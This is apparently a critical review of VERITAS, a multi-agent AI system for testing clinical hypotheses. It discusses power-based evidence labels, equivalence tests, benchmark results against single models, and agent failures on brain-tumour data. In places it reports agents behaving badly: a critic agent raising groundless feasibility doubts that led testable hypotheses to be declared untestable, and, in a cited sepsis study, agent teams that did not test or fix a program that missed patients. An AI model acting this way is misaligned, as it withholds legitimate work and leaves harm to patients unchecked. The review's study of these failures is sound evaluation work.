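power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96), where z = arctanh(r₀) × √(n − 3)

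and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. One heart hypothesis is that weight correlates with ejection fraction in the 30 normal controls. For r₀ = 0.3, the power is 0.36. With all 150 patients in the dataset it would be 0.96.

For survival, the formula is similar to the one for two groups:

λ = ln(HR₀) × √(D × q₁ × q₂)

HR₀ is the smallest hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' death rates) of interest, D is the number of deaths, and q₁ and q₂ are the groups' shares of the patients. The power here is the probability that a normal variable with mean λ is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

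This formula gives a power of 0.35 for the IDH hypothesis, using 228 deaths, groups of 28 and 367, and the stated hazard ratio of 1.5, but Stoffl and colleagues report 0.72. The difference doesn't affect the label because the result was significant. For a non-significant result, an error this large could easily change the label from "underpowered" to "refuted".

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

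The benchmark has three settings for the smallest effect of interest. To see how much the choice matters, Stoffl and colleagues applied each setting to the whole benchmark and recalculated the correct labels.

| Setting | Smallest difference between groups (d) | Smallest correlation (r) | Underpowered | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 23 |
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 | 19 |
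| Strict | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13 | 14 |

Switching from the standard to the strict setting changes five labels, and switching from the standard to the loose setting changes four others. All nine changes are between "refuted" and "underpowered". As the rule implies, the counts of supported and invalid hypotheses stay the same in every setting, at 32 and 5. The list of individual hypotheses has 34 supported, however, and it is unclear why the two counts differ.

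The choice changed the labels of 9 of the 27 hypotheses without a significant result. Stoffl and colleagues conclude that the labels have limited sensitivity to the choice, but 9 of 64 is a small share partly because the total includes 32 supported and 5 invalid hypotheses whose labels could never have changed.

In the benchmark itself, each hypothesis has its own setting. All 18 heart hypotheses that compare a single measurement between two groups use the loose setting, d = 0.8. This raises the power for two groups of 30 from 0.48 to 0.86, so a non-significant result counts as a refutation. With the standard setting, every such result would count as underpowered.

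The reason for the loose setting is questionable. Stoffl and colleagues describe it as the one for "large-effect hypotheses", which suggests that they based it on the effect size they expected rather than the smallest effect that would matter. In the heart run, 0.8 standard deviations is about 5.5 percentage points of ejection fraction. A cardiologist would have to decide whether a difference of four points matters, and the answer doesn't depend on how large the difference usually is in patients with dilated cardiomyopathy.

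In *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018) call conventional effect sizes such as 0.5 the weakest justification for a smallest effect of interest. They prefer reasons specific to the subject, such as the smallest improvement that patients notice, or a comparison of costs and benefits. Stoffl and colleagues acknowledge that some fields may need their own thresholds.

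The agents and the evaluation software assume different smallest effects, which makes some verdicts look like reasoning mistakes when they are not. When planning a comparison of groups, the agents always calculate power for d = 0.5. For example, one heart hypothesis is that the full left ventricle is smaller in patients with thickened heart muscle than in normal controls. The correct label is "refuted", so the benchmark expects the verdict NO. Both teams usually answered INCONCLUSIVE, probably because the planned power was only 0.48.

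### Testing for the absence of an effect

Statisticians can show more directly that an effect is too small to matter by using an equivalence test. This test reverses the usual null hypothesis. It assumes that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, Δ, in either direction, and checks whether the data give evidence against this. Lakens (2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests, in *Equivalence Tests*. Stoffl and colleagues name the work of Lakens and colleagues on equivalence testing as the direct precursor of their labels.

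Each direction gets its own test:

t_L = (observed effect + Δ) / standard error

t_U = (observed effect − Δ) / standard error

The researcher can reject effects of −Δ or lower if t_L is high enough, and effects of +Δ or higher if t_U is low enough. When both tests are significant at 0.05, the true effect probably lies between −Δ and +Δ, and the researcher may call the groups equivalent. The researcher can easily get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between these limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

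The labels omit this step, which can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a study compares two groups of 30 patients and finds a difference of 0.45 standard deviations in the hypothesized direction. The standard error is √(2/30) = 0.258, so t is 0.45 / 0.258 = 1.74 and p is about 0.09. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.8 standard deviations, the power to detect it is 0.86 and the hypothesis is labeled "refuted".

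The 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.88 and contains 0.8, so the study hasn't ruled out an effect large enough to matter. The lower test succeeds easily (t_L = 4.84), but the upper test fails (t_U = −1.36, one-sided p = 0.09). The interval also excludes zero, so the data somewhat favour the hypothesis that is labelled refuted under the rule. If the smallest effect of interest were 0.5, the same data would be labelled "underpowered", which describes them much better.

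The problem also occurs at other values. With 30 patients per group and a smallest effect of 0.8, the hypothesis counts as refuted under the rule whenever the observed difference is below 0.52, whereas an equivalence test would require it to be below 0.37.

The risk of a wrong refutation is also higher than with two one-sided tests, which keep it at or below 5%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the smallest effect of interest, the probability that the study misses it is one minus the power. This is 14% in the example and can be as high as 20%, because the rule allows power as low as 0.80.

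Equivalence tests don't need many more patients than ordinary tests. According to Lakens, an equivalence test with 80% power needs 28 patients per group for limits of ±0.8 and 70 for ±0.5, provided the true effect is zero. An ordinary test needs 26 and 64 to detect effects of those sizes. The heart dataset has groups of 30, so it is large enough for equivalence tests with the looser limits of ±0.8.

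Lakens distinguishes four outcomes when researchers run both kinds of test. For an effect in the hypothesized direction, they correspond to the labels as follows:

| Different from zero? | Equivalent? | Meaning | VERITAS label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An effect exists and may be large enough to matter | Supported |
| Yes | Yes | An effect exists but is too small to matter | Supported |
| No | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter | Refuted if power is at least 0.80, otherwise underpowered |
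| No | No | The data are insufficient | Underpowered if power is below 0.80, otherwise refuted |

The third row contains the opposite error. With 25 patients per group and no observed difference, the 90% interval is −0.47 to 0.47. This rules out an effect of 0.8, but the power is only 0.79, so the label is "underpowered".

### Significant but trivial effects

The second row of the table matters most in large datasets. Suppose a study with 500 patients per group finds a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The p-value is 0.02 and the label is "supported". But the 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.25, is far below a smallest effect of interest of 0.8, or even 0.5. The rule never compares the observed effect with the smallest effect of interest, which it uses only to calculate power.

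This could happen with the brain-tumour data. Stoffl and colleagues compare 396 grade 4 tumours with 56 grade 2 tumours and set the smallest effect of interest at 0.8 for several measurements. In a t-test with these group sizes, any difference above about 0.28 in the hypothesized direction would be significant.

A minimum-effect test would fix this. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes such tests as a way to find out whether an effect is meaningful. The null hypothesis is that the effect is no larger than the smallest effect of interest, and researchers reject it only if the whole interval lies above that value. The heart hypothesis would pass easily, since the difference in ejection fraction was 42.6 points and the limit would be about 5.5. A clinician would learn much more from a label based on this test than from the current "supported".

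### The dispute about power after the fact

Calculating power after a study has a bad reputation among statisticians. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found recommendations for the practice in 19 applied journals and argued that it is fundamentally flawed as a way to interpret results.

Their best-known target is "observed power", which is power calculated as if the effect found in the study were the true effect. It adds no information because the p-value already determines it. When p is exactly 0.05, observed power is about one half, and in ordinary tests it falls as p rises. In the example with a difference of 0.45, it would be about 0.40. If VERITAS used observed power, a t-test with a non-significant result could practically never reach 0.80, and VERITAS would return "refuted" only for significant effects in the wrong direction.

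Stoffl and colleagues cite this criticism and answer that they never use the observed effect. The evaluation software takes the number of patients from the finished analysis and the effect size from a setting stored with the hypothesis. This fully answers the objection to observed power. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) also reports other researchers' warning that this objection doesn't apply to every power calculation made after data collection.

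But Hoenig and Heisey also raise an objection that does apply to VERITAS. They reject using the power to detect a preset, meaningful effect as evidence that the effect is absent. In one of their examples, a study finds a mean of 2 with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The result isn't significant, and the power to detect a true mean of 4 is 0.97. Judged by power, a true mean of 4 is very unlikely, yet the interval includes it.

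Drug regulators had met this problem earlier, when companies sought to show that two versions of a drug reach the blood in equal amounts. The standard method was to look for a non-significant difference and an estimated power of at least 0.80, which is also the VERITAS condition for refuting a hypothesis without a significant result. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), by Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that this method penalizes precise studies.

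In his example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable and the observed difference is 10. Under the old method, the drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6, but not if it is 2, because the difference is then statistically significant. Yet the study with the smaller standard error is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. Two one-sided tests give the sensible answer in both cases.

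The VERITAS rule gives equally strange results. In the table below, every study finds a difference of 0.45 in the hypothesized direction, the smallest effect of interest is 0.8, and only the number of patients changes.

| Patients per group | p-value | Power for d = 0.8 | 90% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | −0.08 to 0.98 | Underpowered |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.02 to 0.88 | Refuted |
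| 40 | 0.048 | 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.82 | Supported |

As the number of patients grows, the evidence for an effect gets steadily stronger, but the label goes from "underpowered" to "refuted" and then to "supported". The intervals are clearer because they narrow around the same value, and all three still include 0.8.

### A label the agents can't argue with

The rule reliably prevents an agent's argument from changing the label. An agent can write a persuasive paragraph about why p = 0.07 is "nearly significant" and enter the verdict YES, but the label will still be "refuted" or "underpowered". The software computes the label from the saved statistics, so identical statistics always give the same label. A reader who knows the smallest effect of interest can recalculate the label in a few minutes. For a comparison of groups, the required fields of the results file are enough to do this, and the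 group averages confirm the direction if the agent saved them. The smallest effect of interest is stored with the benchmark; the plan for the heart run contains only the agents' planning value of 0.5. A clinician with a new hypothesis would have to choose the smallest effect of interest and should record it before the analysis.

The agents can still influence the label by changing the test, the adjustments or which patients are included. These changes aren't visible in the label, so a reader has to compare the script with the plan to detect them.

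The rule's statistical weaknesses don't come from its being fixed. An equivalence test and a minimum-effect test are just as mechanical, and the software could run approximate versions of both from the effect sizes and group sizes it already collects.

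## Sixty-four hypotheses: what dividing the work adds

Because the evidence label follows a fixed rule, Stoffl and colleagues could score VERITAS automatically on many hypotheses. They ran it on 64, ten times each, and gave the same hypotheses to five setups in which one model works alone. In their headline result, the frontier team reached the right verdict on 81.4% of the testable hypotheses, compared with 61.0% for a single model with the same phase instructions. They attribute the 20-point difference to the team. The gap shrinks to about five points against a better single model, and shrinks further once unfinished runs count for every system.

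### The benchmark

Half of the hypotheses concern the 150 heart patients in ACDC. The other half concern 501 patients with gliomas, from a public dataset of the University of California, San Francisco, which includes age, sex, survival, extent of surgery and several genetic markers. There are six levels of difficulty:

| Level | What a test needs | Hypotheses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Data that the dataset lacks | 5 | Gliomas with an IDH mutation are more often in the frontal lobe |
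| 1 | The patient table only | 9 | Taller patients weigh more |
| 2 | One measurement from the scans | 23 | Grade 4 tumours contain more dead tissue than grade 2 tumours |
| 3 | A quantity built from several measurements | 6 | The ratio of muscle mass to chamber volume is higher in thickened hearts than in dilated ones |
| 4 | Scans and patient data together | 16 | Taller patients have larger left ventricles |
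| 5 | Several variables in one model | 5 | Patients with grade 4 tumours live longer if the MGMT gene is chemically silenced, allowing for age and surgery |

Stoffl and colleagues intended 37 of the hypotheses as positive controls, which are true according to established medical knowledge. Another 12 are negative controls, mostly true statements that have been reversed, such as the claim that ejection fraction is higher in dilated cardiomyopathy. Four have no plausible basis, for example that heavier patients have more frames in their heart films. Six concern groups thought too small for a clear answer, and five are untestable.

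The reference answers come from a separate analysis. It starts from experts' masks for the heart scans and the dataset's own tumour masks for the brain scans, applies a standard test for each kind of hypothesis, and labels the result with the fixed rule. A domain expert checked the answers. Because the answers depend on these datasets, a hypothesis that textbooks accept can still count as refuted. This happened to four of the 37 positive controls, including the hypothesis that a larger share of dead tissue goes with shorter survival. The supplement labels a fifth control, that dead tissue makes up a larger share of grade 4 than of grade 2 tumours, "supported" in one place and "refuted" in another.

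The correct answer is YES for 34 of the 59 testable hypotheses, so a program that always answered YES would be right 58% of the time without looking at any data.

### Five single models

The comparison systems form a ladder, on which each step changes what the model has to do for itself:

- **Direct answer.** The model gets the averages and other summary statistics for each group and gives a verdict without writing code.
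- **Ready-made table.** The model gets a table with every patient's measurements and writes one script to analyse it.
- **One script.** The model gets only the hypothesis and the documentation of the interface. Its single script has to find the patients, load the masks, calculate the measurements and run the test.
- **Iterative.** The model has the same access but can see the output of its script and revise it, for up to three rounds.
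- **Phased.** The model also gets the VERITAS instructions for planning, coding and interpretation, and works through them alone.

The local versions all use GPT-OSS-20B, and the frontier versions use GPT-5.2. Verdict accuracy is how often the system's YES, NO or INCONCLUSIVE matches the reference. Evidence accuracy is how often the label computed from the system's own statistics matches the reference, so a lucky guess at the verdict doesn't count. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of single runs that were right, and the number after it is the percentage of hypotheses on which the majority of ten runs was right.

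| System | Local, evidence | Local, verdict | Frontier, evidence | Frontier, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 56.1 / 55.9 | – | 55.9 / 55.9 |
| Ready-made table | 58.1 / 61.0 | 63.8 / 62.7 | 63.7 / 69.5 | 70.7 / 69.5 |
| One script | 39.0 / 40.7 | 63.2 / 59.3 | 52.9 / 61.0 | 72.8 / 76.3 |
| Iterative | 46.3 / 52.5 | 66.0 / 66.1 | 64.7 / 64.4 | 76.6 / 74.6 |
| Phased | 55.1 / 57.6 | 58.0 / 61.0 | 60.8 / 59.3 | 65.5 / 61.0 |
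| VERITAS | 63.4 / 67.8 | 71.4 / 71.2 | 70.0 / 76.3 | 81.0 / 81.4 |

VERITAS has the highest number in every column. Models that answer directly do slightly worse than a program that always outputs YES, so writing code helps.

The table omits the untestable hypotheses. The frontier team recognised them as untestable in every run, as did nearly all the single models. The local team did so in only 74% of runs, so here dividing the work among small models made the results worse.

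### Choosing the opponent

Stoffl and colleagues measure what the team adds by comparing it with the phased single model, because both follow the same instructions. The frontier team gains 20.4 points over the single model and the local team gains 10.2. The researchers suggest that discussion between agents becomes more valuable as the models improve.

The phase instructions made the single model's verdicts worse. The iterative frontier model got 74.6% of hypotheses right by majority vote without them and 61.0% with them, so anyone using a single model would leave them out. Beating the phased model therefore shows only that a team does better than one model when both follow these instructions, not that teams are better at testing hypotheses in general.

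By majority vote, the strongest single model is the one-script version in the frontier class (76.3%) and the iterative version in the local class (66.1%). VERITAS leads each by 5.1 points, or three hypotheses out of 59. The lead is the same in both classes, so the supposed growth with model strength does not appear in this comparison.

A lead of three hypotheses is weak evidence. In the case most favourable to VERITAS, it would be right on three hypotheses that the single model missed and never wrong where the single model was right, and an exact test on those three disagreements would still give p = 0.25. The reported counts also differ by one hypothesis for each team. The supplement's list of individual results gives 49 correct majority verdicts for the frontier team and 43 for the local team, while the percentages in the main table correspond to 48 and 42.

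VERITAS also gets more attempts. It can run code up to eight times in each coding round, while the iterative model gets three rounds in all. The frontier team averaged about six executions per heart run and seven per brain run. The local team also has a 30-billion-parameter coding model that the single models it is compared with lack. Some of the gain could come from these extra attempts and the extra model. The single models have an advantage too, because they start with finished masks or measurements, while VERITAS has to request its own segmentations.

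### Runs without a verdict

A VERITAS run can stop before the agents reach a verdict, for instance because the results file lacks a required field. Of each team's 590 runs on testable hypotheses, the frontier team reached a verdict in 552 and the local team in 486. The verdict accuracies of 81.0% and 71.4% include only those runs. Counting missing verdicts as wrong lowers the accuracies to 75.6% and 58.8%.

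Comparing these directly with the iterative model's 76.6% and 66.0% would not establish that VERITAS does worse, because the iterative model's figures seem to leave out unfinished runs too, although Stoffl and colleagues state that the single models always produce output. The iterative model was right in 96.6% of heart verdicts and 53.9% of brain verdicts. If all 290 heart runs and 300 brain runs were included, its average would be 74.9%. The average reaches 76.6% only if about 45 brain runs are missing. The same calculation reproduces the published averages of the other single models almost exactly, so their scores do cover every run.

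| System | Local, as reported | Local, all runs | Frontier, as reported | Frontier, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made table | 63.8 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| One script | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Iterative | 66.0 | about 58 | 76.6 | about 71 |
| Phased | 58.0 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| VERITAS | 71.4 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 75.6 |

On equal terms, the frontier team leads the best single model by about three points. The local team is five points behind a single model given a ready-made table, and about level with a program that always outputs YES. Counting a crash as an error is harsh in one respect, because a clinician can see that a run has crashed and restart it, but can't tell a wrong verdict from a right one by looking at it.

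The advantage in evidence accuracy is better supported. These scores cover all 590 runs, so they need no correction. The frontier team got 70.0% of labels right and the iterative model 64.7%, a difference of 31 runs. The local team also leads its nearest rival by 5.3 points. By majority vote, VERITAS is ahead by four hypotheses in each class, a small but consistent lead.

VERITAS also tends to give readers more to check. The frontier team's output included the test name, group sizes, an effect size and a p-value in 86.6% of runs, compared with 70.5% for the iterative model and 81.2% for the one-script model. In the local class, however, the one-script model included all four more often than the team did (82.3% against 77.3%).

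### Worse on hearts, better on brains

The results differ between the two datasets in a way the averages don't show. On the heart hypotheses, the iterative frontier model gave the right verdict 96.6% of the time and VERITAS 78.9%. Stoffl and colleagues attribute the gap to unfinished runs, but the 78.9% already excludes them, and counting them as wrong lowers it only to 77.2%.

The individual results suggest a different cause. The frontier team's majority vote was wrong on five heart hypotheses, and each time the verdict was INCONCLUSIVE. Three of the five were reversed statements, such as the claim that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a higher ejection fraction than normal controls. Their ejection fraction is far lower, so the answer should be NO, and the agents' instructions allow INCONCLUSIVE only when a result isn't significant. The agents may have used a one-sided test, which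 looks for an effect only in the hypothesized direction. It would return a p-value near 1, and the agents would then recall the planning phase's warning about low power. In any case, the statistics were fine, because the fixed rule labelled all three hypotheses correctly.

The benchmark's strongest evidence for dividing the work comes from the brain hypotheses. Counting all runs, the frontier team got 74.0% of its verdicts right, while the best single model got 60.9%, barely above the 60% that always answering YES would score.

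The brain labels are weaker evidence that dividing the work helps. VERITAS got 50.7% of them right and the iterative model 34.7%, which Stoffl and colleagues describe as a lead of more than 16 points over the best single model. But their supplement shows that the frontier model got 50.0% when it was given a ready-made table of measurements. The team's advantage on this dataset was therefore mostly in getting measurements out of the interface, which helps only clinicians who don't already have such a table.

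Many correct verdicts on brain tumours also lack valid statistics. All five hypotheses at level 5 are true, so a system can score well there by always answering YES, and some single models reached 92% on verdicts with no correct labels. The frontier team's majority vote was YES for all five hypotheses, but its label was right for only one. Across the benchmark, its majority verdict and majority label were both right for 41 of 59 hypotheses, or 69%. That seems a better summary than 81.4%, because the system is promoted for producing traceable conclusions.

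### Taking the local team apart

Stoffl and colleagues also changed one part of the local team at a time and reran the benchmark. The verdict scores again cover only finished runs.

| Change | Evidence accuracy | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 71.4 |
| No critic | 60.8 | 73.2 |
| Critic in every phase | 53.2 | 66.5 |
| 8-billion-parameter models in every role | 19.0 | 65.9 |
| General model in place of the coding model | 59.5 | 80.0 |
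| Larger version of the segmentation model | 56.6 | 70.6 |
| Experts' masks in place of automatic ones | 46.9 | 77.2 |
| Half the space for text | 59.7 | 72.0 |
| Twice the space for text | 60.3 | 72.7 |
| No randomness in the models' choice of words | 58.5 | 72.6 |

Having the critic also take part in planning and interpretation lowered evidence accuracy by ten points. In the transcripts, Stoffl and colleagues found that the critic raised groundless doubts about feasibility, after which the principal investigator declared testable hypotheses untestable or substituted another measurement. The critic also argued for adjusting simple comparisons for other variables, and the longer discussions added to the text the coding model had to read. Some of the loss may be due more to the scoring than to the critic, since an adjusted test can be defensible and still differ from the reference analysis.

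Evidence accuracy fell by 16.5 points when the team used experts' masks, and on the brain hypotheses it fell from 36.7% to 13.0%. This is strange because the reference answers themselves come from expert masks. Stoffl and colleagues suggest that the different file format caused minor difficulties. They add that most brain hypotheses depend on patient data anyway and that all sources of masks do about equally badly there. But in their own material, 22 of the 30 testable brain hypotheses need a measurement from the tumour, and 13.0% is far below 36.7%. Trouble with the format is still the most likely explanation, but it can't have been minor. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how much improving the segmentation would help.

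Every change in the table lowered evidence accuracy, including both reducing and increasing the space for text. Perhaps the default settings are the best in general. Or the developers may have chosen them because they did best on these hypotheses, in which case 63.4% slightly overstates how accurate the system would be on new ones.

A verdict score can mean little. The small-model team got two thirds of its finished verdicts right even though four out of five of its labels were wrong.

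### Can structure replace size?

Stoffl and colleagues conclude that dividing the work "substitutes for model scale". The results give this some support, since the local team's evidence accuracy of 63.4% is about the same as that of the single frontier models with a ready-made table (63.7%) or with three rounds of code (64.7%).

When all runs count, the local team scores 58.8% on verdicts and the one-script frontier model scores 72.8%, so structure doesn't make up for model size there. Using better models in the same structure also adds 6.6 points of evidence accuracy. With 8-billion-parameter models throughout, evidence accuracy with the same structure falls to 19.0%. Structure can therefore make up for some difference in model size if at least the planning and coding models are good enough. Otherwise, the agents pass each other plans and files that they can't turn into working statistics.

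Models stronger than GPT-5.2 have since come out, but Stoffl and colleagues report no results with them. A newer single model might well close the gap on the brain hypotheses, or a team of newer models might widen it.

### Teams elsewhere, with the effort held equal

Most comparisons of teams with single agents let the team use more model calls. Five agents discussing a question for three rounds use about 15 calls, and a single model might also improve if it answered 15 times and took a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine published studies with this in mind. The team had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it no longer won against a vote over several answers from the same model. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points worse than voting or single models on a matched budget.

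The nine studies are not a fair sample, since six were designed as sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns against applying their average to the whole field. Most of the 53 wins that disappeared were also small enough that they could have been noise in the first place. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) was the only study with a positive average. At comparable cost, it found that voting among a single model's answers scored 68.7% at best, a debate among four agents scored 70.0%, and a layered combination of five models scored 71.4%.

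The VERITAS results allow a rough version of this check, because each single model ran ten times. A vote over ten runs of the one-script frontier model gets 76.3% of verdicts right, while one run of the frontier team gets 75.6%, counting unfinished runs. Ten scripts probably cost no more than one VERITAS run, which includes two discussions and repeated coding. On evidence labels, the vote gets only 61.0% right, compared with the team's 70.0%, so voting can replace the team for reaching a verdict but not for producing the right statistics.

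Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives three conditions under which communication can help: agents hold different information, they have an outside check that accepts correct changes and rejects wrong ones, or they run on different models that make different mistakes. VERITAS meets each condition to a small degree. Only its imaging specialist can use certain tools, a sandbox exposes broken code, and the local team uses models from two developers. The iterative model also has the sandbox, however.

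Giving agents different information can also hurt their performance. In an experiment with a small open model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split each puzzle's clues among five agents and let them debate. They solved 18% of the puzzles, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while a single copy with all the clues solved 93%. The agents mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of puzzles. A more capable model would presumably do better, but VERITAS carries a similar risk wherever the coding model depends on the plan to learn what the others decided.

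Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single models and teams the same number of tokens (pieces of text) for thinking. On questions that require linking several facts, the single models did as well as the teams or better. Tran and Kiela predict that teams catch up when a single model makes poor use of a long text. This might explain why the phased model did so badly on brain tumours. It had to keep the plan, the code and the output in one growing text, whereas each VERITAS phase passes on a structured file.

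*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a three-role team tied with a single agent that made the same number of model calls. The difference was 1.5 points (p = 0.80), and the team did not pull ahead even with two to three times as much computation.

Whether a team helps also depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools and total number of steps. On financial analysis, where agents could search different sources in parallel, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and finish,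 while the teams divided this work into unnecessary subtasks and used their steps on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a task. The VERITAS labels fit this pattern. On the heart dataset, the team got 90.0% right, compared with 95.9% for the iterative frontier model. On the brain dataset, the team got 50.7% right, compared with 34.7% for the frontier model. Two datasets can't confirm a threshold, and the statistical model behind the 45% figure explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. If the threshold holds even roughly, better single models will leave fewer hypotheses for which a team is worth using.

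They report that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, but teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

Large teams can help when software can check each piece of the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and prove them correct, splitting hard proofs into smaller goals. Up to about 1,200 model calls, using extra computation to enlarge one such team worked better than using it to start a second copy. For agents working in sequence, this held only up to about 22 calls. Software can check much less of a hypothesis test. It can confirm that a script runs and that a file has the right fields, but no comparable check detects when the agents have adjusted for the wrong variable.

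### Nobody's job

Dividing work can also leave gaps between the parts. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either a single agent or a manager with eight coders built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of five models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the difference was five points or less. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, so using a stronger model doesn't reliably widen or narrow the difference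 between a team and a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in the team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and those that noticed missed cases were less likely to fix them, often because the fault lay outside their own module. Averaged over the models, the single agent led by 24 points, but by only 4 after statistical adjustment for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The language model that coded these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have made the link between behaviour and outcome look stronger, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

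Letting agents review each other's work did not reliably help, which agrees with the critic's small effect in VERITAS. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

No agent in VERITAS has that kind of authority. Even the principal investigator can't order a new analysis after seeing the results. Stoffl and colleagues did not test an agent that could go back and change the plan. Such an agent would differ from a critic in every phase, which can only object.

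## Brain-tumour hypotheses that went wrong, and what the saved files showed

No agent in VERITAS can change the plan once the results are in, and for one brain-tumour hypothesis the problem was in the plan. The hypothesis is that tumours without an IDH mutation (IDH-wildtype tumours) have a larger contrast-enhancing part than tumours with the mutation. This difference should have been easy to detect. In the reference analysis of 495 patients, the p-value is 9.67 × 10⁻²⁹ and the rank-biserial correlation is 0.71, which means that a randomly chosen wildtype tumour has a larger enhancing part than a randomly chosen mutant one about 85% of the time. Stoffl and colleagues describe five of the frontier team's runs on this hypothesis, and all five failed.

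### One name too many

One run ended without a verdict. Its plan listed IDH status as the predictor and "group" as a covariate, a variable to adjust for. The coding agent wrote working code, but its results file listed both as predictors. The program that compares results with the plan rejected the file because of the extra predictor, and the run stopped after six attempts.

The mistake is understandable because a covariate enters a regression formula like any other predictor. The agent is also instructed to record adjustments in the results file, but the template that Stoffl and colleagues print has fields only for an outcome and predictors.

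VERITAS saved the code and all six attempts, so a reader with no knowledge of tumours could find the fault by reading the error message and comparing two short lists. Stoffl and colleagues suggest correcting the format or relaxing the check. Either change would have produced a verdict, but probably the wrong one, because "Group" in this dataset most likely means tumour grade, and adjusting for grade led the other four runs to the wrong verdict.

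### Adjusting the effect away

Those four runs finished with the verdict NO. Instead of comparing the two kinds of tumour directly, the agents fitted a regression:

log(1 + enhancing volume) ~ IDH status + grade

The logarithm reduces the influence of a few very large tumours. The grade term makes the model compare tumours of the same grade with each other. The coefficient for IDH status was −0.137 (95% interval −0.643 to 0.368, p = 0.593), and the agents concluded that there was no significant association.

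Whether to adjust for a third variable depends on how it is connected to the other two. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) distinguish the following roles. The arrows mean "influences", and the trial in the last row is imaginary.

| Role | Diagram | Example | Effect of adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | surgery ← age → survival | Older patients may have less extensive surgery and also die sooner | Removes a misleading association |
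| Mediator | IDH status → grade → enhancement | Wildtype tumours tend to reach a high grade, and high-grade tumours enhance more | Removes part of the effect under study |
| Collider | IDH status → trial entry ← enhancement | A trial recruits patients who have either the mutation or a large enhancing tumour | Creates a misleading association |

The agents treated grade as a confounder, but it is mainly a mediator. According to *Optimizing MRI sequence selection for glioma classification*, which uses the same brain scans, 83% of grade 2 tumours have an IDH mutation, compared with 67% of grade 3 and 8% of grade 4. About 94% of the wildtype tumours are grade 4, but fewer than a third of the mutant ones are. Comparing tumours within each grade discards most of this contrast and relies on exceptions, such as the roughly 28 mutant tumours in grade 4 and the 10 wildtype tumours in grade 2.

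The analysis is flawed even if grade is only a pathologist's label for how aggressive a tumour is. Aggressiveness is then the mediator and grade is a consequence of it, and Smit and colleagues explain that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator also blocks part of the causal path.

The regression tests whether IDH status makes a difference among tumours of the same grade. That is a legitimate question, but it differs from the hypothesis, and the data don't firmly rule out a difference. Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 47% less to 44% more enhancing volume in one kind of tumour than in the other (strictly, volume plus one millilitre). The hypothesis was still labelled "refuted" because the formula for power in regressions gives nearly 100% for a dataset of this size.

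I would be cautious about attributing the whole failure to the grade term.

The benchmark also contains the hypothesis that enhancing tissue makes up a larger share of IDH-wildtype tumours after adjustment for grade. Its reference label is "supported", and the frontier team usually got it right, so some connection between IDH status and enhancement remains within grades. Stoffl and colleagues don't report what the agents' script gives without the grade term, but anyone with the saved files could find out by deleting one word from the formula and rerunning the script.

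### Why the checks let it through

The system's rules encouraged the adjustment for grade. Under the planning instructions, the statistician should consider controlling for confounders in correlations and regressions on mixed groups of patients. This advice covered the regression but would not have covered a direct comparison of two groups. Once grade was in the plan, the critic had to block any analysis that left it out. Such rules stop the coding agent from quietly changing an analysis, even when the change would correct it.

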